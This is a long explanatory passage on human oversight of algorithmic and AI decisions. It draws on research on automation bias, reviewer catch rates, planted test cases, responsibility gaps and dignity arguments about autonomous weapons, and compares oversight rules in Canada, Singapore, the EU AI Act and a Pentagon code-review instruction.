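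Doctors scored 84.9 percent when a chatbot's advice was sound and 73.3 percent when half of it was faulty. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 21). If the whole drop came from the three cases with faulty advice, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial was small and used written cases, and real chatbots probably err less often. Since errors are easier to catch when they are common, doctors might be worse at catching the errors of a chatbot that is seldom wrong.

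### Correct outputs that people overturn

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions. The predictions were more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of that judgment, though both were based partly on the same features of the scan.

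In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The result suggests that a few reviewers can improve on the algorithm even when reviewers do worse on average, and that a court could identify them by keeping records for each judge.

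The override rate is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Suppose two reviewers each change 5 percent of a machine's outputs, and 5 percent of its outputs are wrong. One reviewer may have corrected every error, while the other may have missed them all and changed only correct outputs.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers may fail to look for other evidence once they have seen the machine's answer, so one remedy is to make them decide first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first therefore seems to help reviewers catch more of the machine's errors, but also leads them to wrongly override more of its correct answers. This trade-off is worthwhile when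 the machine errs often or when missed errors are much more harmful than wrongful overrides, but not when the machine is nearly always right.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to get 199 people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as making them decide first or wait for the suggestion. With these designs, people relied less on wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an organisation that chooses an interface by asking staff which one they like could pick the least effective.

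Explanations have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can help if it points the reviewer to something they can check, such as the payslip behind an "income mismatch", but one that only makes the answer sound reasonable may lower k.

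Telling people to be careful does not help much. Skitka ran a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. The table shows how many of the six wrong prompts they followed, on average, under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Wrong prompts followed |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 (55%) |
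| People rely too much on such aids; these are the usual errors, and you must check | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the last group did significantly better than the first. The word "Verify" next to each prompt had no significant effect, and none of the instructions helped students notice events that the aid did not announce. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. On this evidence, awareness helps, but students who had it still followed more than 40% of the wrong prompts.

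### Time, information, skill and penalties

Reviewers need enough time to use the evidence they have. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong answer when they had longer to decide. That supports limits on workload, at least where the reviewer has something to read or work out. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. A cap of 40 cases a day might therefore do more for an official who compares documents than for one who watches a screen for rare faults.

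Missing information limits the catch rate, k. If 40 percent of errors are visible only in documents that the reviewer never receives, k cannot exceed 60 percent except by luck. But the students in the flight simulation had all the information they needed and did not look at it, so more data on the screen would not have helped them.

People can also lose the skill they need to notice errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, reports on colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI that points out growths, but in only 22.4 percent of those they examined without the AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the AI did make doctors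 worse at finding growths unaided, they may also become worse at noticing those the AI misses. Hospitals could schedule regular unaided work to preserve the skill, but the study did not test that.

Penalties for overriding are harder to study in a laboratory, where nobody's job is at risk. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews suggested a need for guidance on when to override. Holding reviewers responsible for mistakes may not fix this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

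### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries plant false threats to keep baggage screeners alert. The system, called Threat Image Projection, works in four steps:

1. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. If the screener reports the false threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test.
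4. Supervisors track each screener's results, and anyone who falls below the standard for the month has to retrain.

Planted cases measure how often reviewers catch errors and may also raise that rate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later version with eye tracking, the share of targets found rose from 68 to 76 percent.

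The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Becker and colleagues used eye tracking and found that planted targets drew people's attention to similar shapes but did not make them search the whole display more thoroughly.

A benefits agency that plants invented employers in its test cases may therefore make officials better at spotting invented employers, but not at noticing that a job ended before the claim began. Its measured k will also overstate how often officials catch errors that nobody thought to plant. The agency should base its planted cases on errors found in random spot checks and change them as the software changes. It must also remove each planted error before it takes effect, so that nobody is refused benefits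 because of a test.

The targets in these experiments were not very rare, and the evidence from other studies is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in earlier experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

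### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. As with the chain of reviewers in Kabul, that is true only if their misses are independent. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, they both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of the machine's errors, the share that both miss depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ. They both miss 16 percent of the errors when ρ is 0, 28 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 40 percent when ρ is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing new.

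Experiments disagree about whether a person who misses a target once is more likely than usual to miss it again. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite work by Li and colleagues in which people who missed a T among Ls were about as likely as usual to find it on a second viewing. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one comparison, people missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected by chance. A second look helps more when the first miss was a lapse of attention than when the target is hard to see. Two people reviewing an AI's output may also miss the same errors because both have read the same convincing explanation.

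A second reviewer may not help if the two people work side by side. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students followed as many wrong prompts from a computer aid as students working alone, and missed as many events that the aid failed to announce. One possible reason is that people put in less effort when they share responsibility. The pairs shared a screen and the aid, and the second student also had arithmetic to do, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two people working separately. To get that benefit, an organisation should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second, and ideally give the second a different source of information.

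The effect also depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each independently catches 60 percent of errors and overturns 3 percent of correct outputs.

| Rule | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 3% |
| Two reviewers; either can overturn the output | 16% | 5.9% |
| Two reviewers; both must agree to overturn it | 64% | 0.09% |

Two reviewers who must agree before overturning a machine's output miss more errors than one reviewer would. Letting either of them overturn it alone nearly doubles the wrongful overrides. If the machine is seldom wrong, those extra overrides could easily outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. A third person could settle disagreements, but would add to the cost of review.

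### Green's critique of oversight rules

Governments have written human oversight into many laws without this kind of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thought the research showed that people mostly can't. According to Wilson and colleagues, he also argued that such rules do harm by allowing agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.

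Green proposed "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, which in effect means measuring k before relying on it. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether the agency could go ahead.

Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but would keep human oversight and design it better. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards borrowed from democratic institutions, such as limited terms for overseers and decisions by more than one person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should regulate the person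 and the machine as a single system. They also argue that lawmakers should specify what they want the person to do, since correcting errors is only one possible purpose.

Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too sweeping. The participants who identified birds corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, and the child welfare staff resisted faulty scores. But both groups had knowledge the machine lacked, and an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers do. Green's argument about who has to produce the evidence is stronger. An agency that has tested its software properly already has past cases with known answers, so it could run a trial with planted errors before launch at fairly little cost.

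His proposal is harder to apply when the existing system is also bad. Officials working without software might wrongly refuse 10 percent of claims, while software with weak human oversight would wrongly refuse 5 percent. Blocking the software until the agency proves that its reviewers are effective would then leave more people without money they are owed. The agency would need to compare the whole new process with the old one, and it could still measure k to learn whether the reviewers were worth paying for.

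## Reasons to require a person even when the machine errs less

Suppose the agency runs that trial and finds that its software wrongly refuses 2 percent of claims on its own, but 3 percent when an official reviews each one. On accuracy alone, the agency should stop paying for the reviews. But Crootof and colleagues also list accountability and dignity among the purposes a person can serve. Defenders of the official could say that somebody must be answerable for each refusal, that judgment by a machine offends the claimant's dignity, or that the agency owes her a hearing before someone who can depart from the rule. All three could be true even if the official makes the decisions less accurate.

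### Who answers for a learning machine

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Operators can learn from an ordinary machine's manual what it will do, so they accept responsibility when they use it as instructed. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can create what Matthias called a responsibility gap. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had chosen the new settings.

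*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to war. Its example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and they did not control what the aircraft learned later. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, since an army that kills people without anyone answering for their deaths treats them like vermin. A lower error rate would not meet this objection, because even if the aircraft committed one such crime where human pilots would have committed ten, nobody could answer for it.

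Matthias and Sparrow both doubted that human approval could close the gap permanently. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, Matthias argued that nobody would need the software if an expert could check every result. That may be true of a remote clinic, but in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI saved a lot of work even though a radiologist read every mammogram. Sparrow thought approval would work until combat became too fast for it. He also asked whether a pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe could be responsible for firing when the computer was wrong.

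### What a click adds

The Israeli officer who described approving bombings after about 20 seconds could presumably have refused, but had no time to learn whether the man on the screen was a militant. By Matthias's test, the officer could hardly be held responsible for the misidentification. But the officer could still be held responsible for approving a bombing without knowing whom it would kill, and so could whoever set the pace.

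In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when a machine narrows their choices. They had 274 participants watch videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. In each, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all, but an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

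Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause it, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. They could still formally refuse, but across all groups people rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone.

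Two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible, so a company could produce that feeling by adding a useless second button. The study measured feelings in a simulation, and people can feel responsible when they are not. But the group with only one action made the best decisions, so the safest design also gave people the least responsibility.

The argument from responsibility therefore supports prior approval only when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to refuse. It gives even less support to a veto that the reviewer has only a few seconds to use.

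### Responsibility for the limits

If the person who approves a decision cannot answer for it, perhaps the people who set up the system can. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that when the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda, kills civilians, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and they think giving one to a robot is too.

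Simpson and Müller compare more reliable robots to bridges. An engineer must build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, an inspector checks it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, but that is hardly a reason not to build bridges. They think a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it redistributes risk fairly, and that governments must regulate this redistribution. They do not think someone has to be responsible for every death.

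Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, separate answering for an outcome from being at fault. Whoever sets a system's limits had a chance to take precautions, so that person must answer for what the system then does, even if they did nothing wrong. The paper builds on a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. A car that brakes and merges perfectly can still fail this condition if it ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.
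- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take responsibility for it.

A commander who knows a weapon well and limits its use accordingly can meet both conditions without approving a single shot.

This supports limits set in advance, as long as a named person sets them, could have refused to, and later inspects the results. Logs help with inspection but cannot replace the person. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences.

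But making people answerable for mistakes that are not their fault may achieve little. A general who signs off on the settings for 10,000 drones would be answerable for every mistake the drones make, but might only have to write a report. For answerability to have any effect, someone has to be able to demand an explanation and act on it.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who barely controlled the technological system absorbs the blame, which protects the system rather than the person.

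One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not deliver more because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

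Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators. The Uber test driver's conviction partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver had also looked away from the road.

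An organisation can meet a demand that "someone be responsible" by putting a junior employee in front of an approve button. In their formal analysis, Chiodo and colleagues describe a related problem, a trade-off between explainability and responsibility that they call unavoidable. If a person only approves or stops a machine's output, it is easy to say afterwards what the person did, but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. If the person answers many queries from the machine along the way, the record makes the result easier to explain, but it becomes hard to say which answer, or which computation in between, caused the harm.

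They argue for the trade-off informally, without proving it, and it may be less strict than they suggest. Investigators could sometimes rerun a recorded process with one answer changed, though they would have to guess how the person would have answered any new questions. The trade-off also concerns how easily a court can identify someone's contribution, not how much blame that person deserves. A court can easily identify the clerk who clicked "refuse", which makes the clerk a convenient scapegoat.

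Chiodo and colleagues still favour more human involvement, and suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, letting victims claim the full amount from any liable employer. Parliament's rule may be the better model for automated systems, because a claimant who has lost her benefits would struggle to sue an agency, a software supplier and a data broker separately for their shares.

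### Dignity and the choice of target

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. A person about to kill can recognise the target as a fellow human being and decide not to. George Orwell wrote that he did not shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running while holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon might well have fired, and the law of war would have allowed it. Leveringhaus (2022) describes this concern as artificial agency replacing human agency.

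Campaigners also cite how widely people share the reaction. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, describes the idea of machines deciding to kill as "abhorrent to almost everyone who considered it".

But people already die in war without anyone recognising them in this way. A crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates usually does not see the people it kills, and a landmine has no operator when it explodes. If the absence of a human relationship makes a death undignified, the argument also counts against much of modern warfare. Heller (2023) also objects that critics of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers, who have cognitive and moral flaws of their own.

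Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect*, where he found that the usual criticisms did not rule out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles against particular kinds of target. He then looked for a deeper objection based on the respect that even enemies owe each other. He thought this objection was weaker than many critics claim but still strong enough to support a ban.

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz put more weight on how an army chooses its targets. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they compare autonomous weapons with colonial warfare and genocide, in which the killers categorized people by certain characteristics and spread responsibility across a system. On this view, using software to target a man because his data resemble a militant's wrongs him, even if an officer approves the strike.

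Soldiers have always chosen targets by category, such as anyone in an enemy uniform. But a soldier in uniform knows that he is a target and can surrender, whereas a man whose data match a profile may not know it. Dignity is therefore a reason to limit whom a system may select and on what evidence, and to require someone to examine each case and approve it before an attack.

### A hearing from someone who can depart from the rule

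A rule can be applied accurately and still miss something important about a person. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death sentence for first-degree murder. According to the lead opinion, the law treated those convicted as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and let nobody consider their character or circumstances. This objection did not depend on juries convicting the wrong people.

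A woman who loses her benefits because she missed a deadline while in hospital has a similar complaint, though the stakes are lower. The software correctly found that she missed the deadline, but she wants to explain why to someone who can decide that the rule should not apply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that whoever judges her should also be someone who could be judged in turn, which a machine cannot be.

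A hearing is worth little if the official has to follow the score. But officials who can make exceptions can also show favouritism or treat two people in the same circumstances differently. If officials keep making the same exception, the agency should probably change the rule, which would also help people who never ask for a hearing.

This argument mainly supports review on request. In the example at the start of this section, having an official review all 10,000 claims would add about 100 wrongful refusals. If officials hear only people whom the software has refused, and can only reverse those refusals, nobody whose claim the software granted loses out. When waiting for a hearing would do serious harm, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect. The US Supreme Court required this for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), because people who lose their benefits may have nothing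 to live on while they appeal. A military target gets no hearing. The nearest equivalent is the chance to surrender, which helps only if the weapon or its operator can recognise a surrender.

### Judgment in design and judgment in the moment

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that speed can make human control impossible, and that testing can make it an illusion even when there is plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators distrust correct outputs, the developers change the display. In her hypothetical example, testers keep rejecting legitimate targets that appear next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. Once the developers remove the misleading detail, the testers agree with the software more often and the results improve. The operator still confirms every target, but on a screen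 designed to produce agreement, which may hide the object when it really is a school bus.

Davidovic also compares an operator who picks out one person carrying a rocket launcher towards a base with one who draws a box on a map and tells the system to attack anyone inside who fits that description. She sees no moral difference if the data are equally good. In practice, the data for the box will often be worse, because nobody has yet looked at the people in it. Her broader worry that pretending to have control distracts from better safeguards, which may include not using AI for some tasks, is more convincing.

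Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would exercise human judgment mainly in design and planning. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. Let p be the chance that this van is dangerous, A the harm of attacking a harmless van, and B the harm of letting a dangerous one through. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting only if

pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A/(A + B)

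If wrongly shooting is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, soldiers should shoot only when they are more than 90 percent sure of the target. If the two are equally bad, 50 percent is enough. Santoro argues that military doctrine and accountable leaders should settle this balance beforehand, so that it does not depend on a soldier's fear or fatigue. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing and intervene if necessary. This argument supports setting limits in advance and being able to shut the system down, but not requiring a person to approve each shot. Everyone in the chain would remain accountable, though an engineer who ignored a known fault would answer for more than one who followed the rules in good faith.

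Even when the balance between A and B is fixed, a soldier still has to work out p. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time with an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue that close combat requires human judgment. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer intent from the context. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. In ground combat among civilians, he wants a person to make the decision using information from AI, which means prior approval.

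Santoro would reply that any cues reliable enough to guide a soldier could go into a model. Soldiers would not have to list them, since neural networks can learn distinctions that people cannot put into words. But the model would need examples from similar situations, and a new war may not supply them in time. Santoro doubts that a person would do better in an unfamiliar situation, but that depends on whether the person knows something the system does not, as Petrov did when he dismissed the Soviet missile warning. Santoro's criticism concerns operators who have no more information than the system, so it does not rule out using a soldier who has more.

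Ramos's own story is weak evidence that people on the spot make fewer mistakes, but a better argument for having a person answer for the decision. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos knew what his men had reported and could have told them to hold fire, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

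## How stakes decide which form is used

The arguments from responsibility and dignity are strongest when a mistake would do grave harm. Cost is also a reason to reserve close review for high-stakes decisions, because a reviewer's time costs about the same whether a decision concerns $20 or somebody's life. Several governments have written rules that require closer human involvement as the stakes rise. These arguments hold for many decisions, but there are large exceptions.

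### What approval saves and what it costs

A simple comparison illustrates the reasoning, with invented numbers that do not describe any real system. Suppose software gets 2 percent of cases wrong (p), a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors (k), and each review costs $15 (c). If one wrong decision does harm L, requiring approval prevents an expected loss per case of

p × k × L = 0.02 × 0.6 × L = 0.012L

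A review after the decision has taken effect can recover only r × p × k × L, where r is the share of the harm that correction can still undo.

| Harm from a wrong decision (L) | Approval prevents, per case | Later review recovers if r is 80% | Later review recovers if r is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.24 | $0.19 | Nothing |
| $1,250 | $15 | $12 | Nothing |
| $5,000 | $60 | $48 | Nothing |

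Approval breaks even when L is $1,250. If L were $20, the organisation would spend $15 to save 24 cents. If it were $5,000, the same $15 would save $60, a net gain of $45. If a wrong decision kills someone, r is zero, so a later review recovers none of the loss, though it may help prevent another death.

In this table approval always beats later review of the same case, but the table leaves out the harm from delay (d) and from wrongful overrides. If w is again the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns, and each wrongful override also does harm L, approval is worthwhile only if

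pkL > c + d + (1 − p)wL

If L is $5,000 and delay does no harm, a reviewer who overturns just 1 percent of correct decisions causes $49 of damage per case, more than the $45 that approval had gained.

Later review can also improve future decisions. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions a month and a wrong one does $100 of harm. Having a person approve every decision would cost $150,000 and prevent $12,000 of harm. Checking 300 at random would cost $4,500. If engineers used the findings to halve the error rate, the software would make 100 fewer errors the next month, saving $10,000, and the saving would continue for as long as the fix worked.

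An organisation also can't judge from severity alone whether approval is worth the money. If a wrong decision does $10 million of harm but the software errs once in a million cases, the expected loss is only $10 per case, of which approval prevents $6. But few organisations could check enough cases to confirm that errors are so rare, and until they do, the severity of the harm is a good reason for caution.

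Referral applies the same comparison to each case, using the machine's estimate of its own chance of error in place of p. The official schemes below mostly set one rule for a whole system or type of action.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much human involvement a system needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes administrative decisions about people and businesses or helps officials make them. Before a department puts such a system into use, it must publish an assessment that places the system in one of four levels. These are the main differences between them in the directive's 2023 text:

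| Level | Score | Typical effects | Individual decisions | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | May go ahead without a person | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | May go ahead without a person | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision | The department's most senior official |
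| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The main changes include better testing and stronger accountability for senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Human involvement still increases with a system's impact level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

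The levels fit the cost comparison fairly well, since they require a person to decide the cases where later correction would undo the least harm. The directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid the assessment by adding a nominal reviewer, the way an organisation might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

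The scoring is less convincing. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a system's share of those points sets its level. Questions about the system's impact, which cover rights, health, money, the environment and reversibility, account for only 52 points, and the question about the type of decision for another 8. A system with the worst possible answers to all of these and no points elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which is Level II, so it could run without a person. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly score points in other sections, for example because it uses sensitive personal data. But the score mixes the stakes with many other factors, and the data section is worth slightly more than the impact section.

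Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department scores at least 80 percent on 41 further questions, on topics such as consultation, audit trails and privacy, the tool deducts 15 percent from the system's risk score. A system with 95 points, or 56 percent, is in Level III. The deduction takes it to about 81 points, or 48 percent, so it drops to Level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. That is reasonable if the safeguards reduce errors or make them easier to undo, as a good appeals process does, but a privacy assessment does neither for someone the software wrongly refuses.

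None of the tool's risk areas covers the catch rate, k. A Level III system must have an official at the end of the process even if that official would catch hardly any of its errors.

### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, 2020) is voluntary guidance for organisations. It suggests placing a decision on a grid by the severity and likelihood of harm from a mistake. The organisation then chooses whether a person should decide, supervise with the ability to take over, or stay out of the process. An online shop's product recommendations, for instance, could do little harm, so no person needs to be involved.

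Two decisions with the same expected loss (severity multiplied by probability) may need different treatment. A 1 percent chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $1. A company can refund the $100 when a customer complains, while the larger loss might bankrupt someone before anyone reviews it. Under the framework, organisations should therefore also consider whether a harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It gives high-speed trading as an example where human approval is not feasible.

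In January 2026 Singapore published a separate framework for AI agents. It rates risk by factors such as whether an agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. It recommends human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before an agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment.

This applies the stakes rule to single actions, whereas Canada gives a whole system one level. Judging each action separately can save a lot of reviewing. If an agent takes 50 actions and two are irreversible, approving all 50 at $15 each would cost $750, while approving only those two would cost $30.

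### The EU AI Act and the two-person check

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but Article 14 generally does not specify whether a person must approve each decision or supervise the system and intervene when necessary.

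It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Police face recognition searches need extra checks because each one makes so many comparisons. If software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, comparing one photograph with 10 million others will produce about ten false matches. Those matches will also be the people who look most like the person in the photograph, so a second reviewer would add more by checking where the matched person was when the photograph was taken than by looking at the same blurred image again.

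The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore drop the check in some of the cases where a mistake would do most harm, since a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest or a refusal of asylum. One argument for the exemption is that police looking for an abducted child may not have time to wait for a second trained reviewer. That argument supports a narrow exception for emergencies better than one for whole fields of government.

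As of early December 2026, Article 14 is law but its duties do not yet apply. An organisation can use a high-risk system without meeting them, although the GDPR and other laws still apply. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

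### AI-written code at the Pentagon

The Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), adopted in September 2026, ties human review of AI-generated code to the stakes. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Other AI-generated code must pass the same reviews and tests as human-written code, or similar ones. The instruction encourages the use of AI-generated code but treats all of it as unverified. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for the result.

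Prior approval suits software changes well because they can usually wait a day, and one approval covers every machine that will run the new software. If an engineer spends an hour reviewing a change, at a cost of $100, and the Pentagon installs it on 1,000 drones, the review costs 10 cents per drone.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot, although a wrong shot can kill, as faulty code can. Much of the difference comes from time, because an engineer can think about code overnight while a crew under missile attack has only seconds to act.

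The code rule also depends on somebody recognising which changes are critical. Suppose an AI tool changes how a drone records its log files. If the files fill the drone's memory, the navigation software may crash in flight. But the change looks harmless, and a developer who classes it as routine will not have to seek the special approval. The drone's safety then depends on ordinary review and testing.

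### High stakes and no time

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) give a general version of the stakes rule in *AI and Human Oversight*. They rate risk on a grid that combines how much an AI system influences a decision with how serious a wrong decision would be. At the highest risk, people keep primary authority and the AI only supports them. At medium to medium-high risk, a person approves the output before it takes effect. At low to medium risk, the system runs by itself under supervision.

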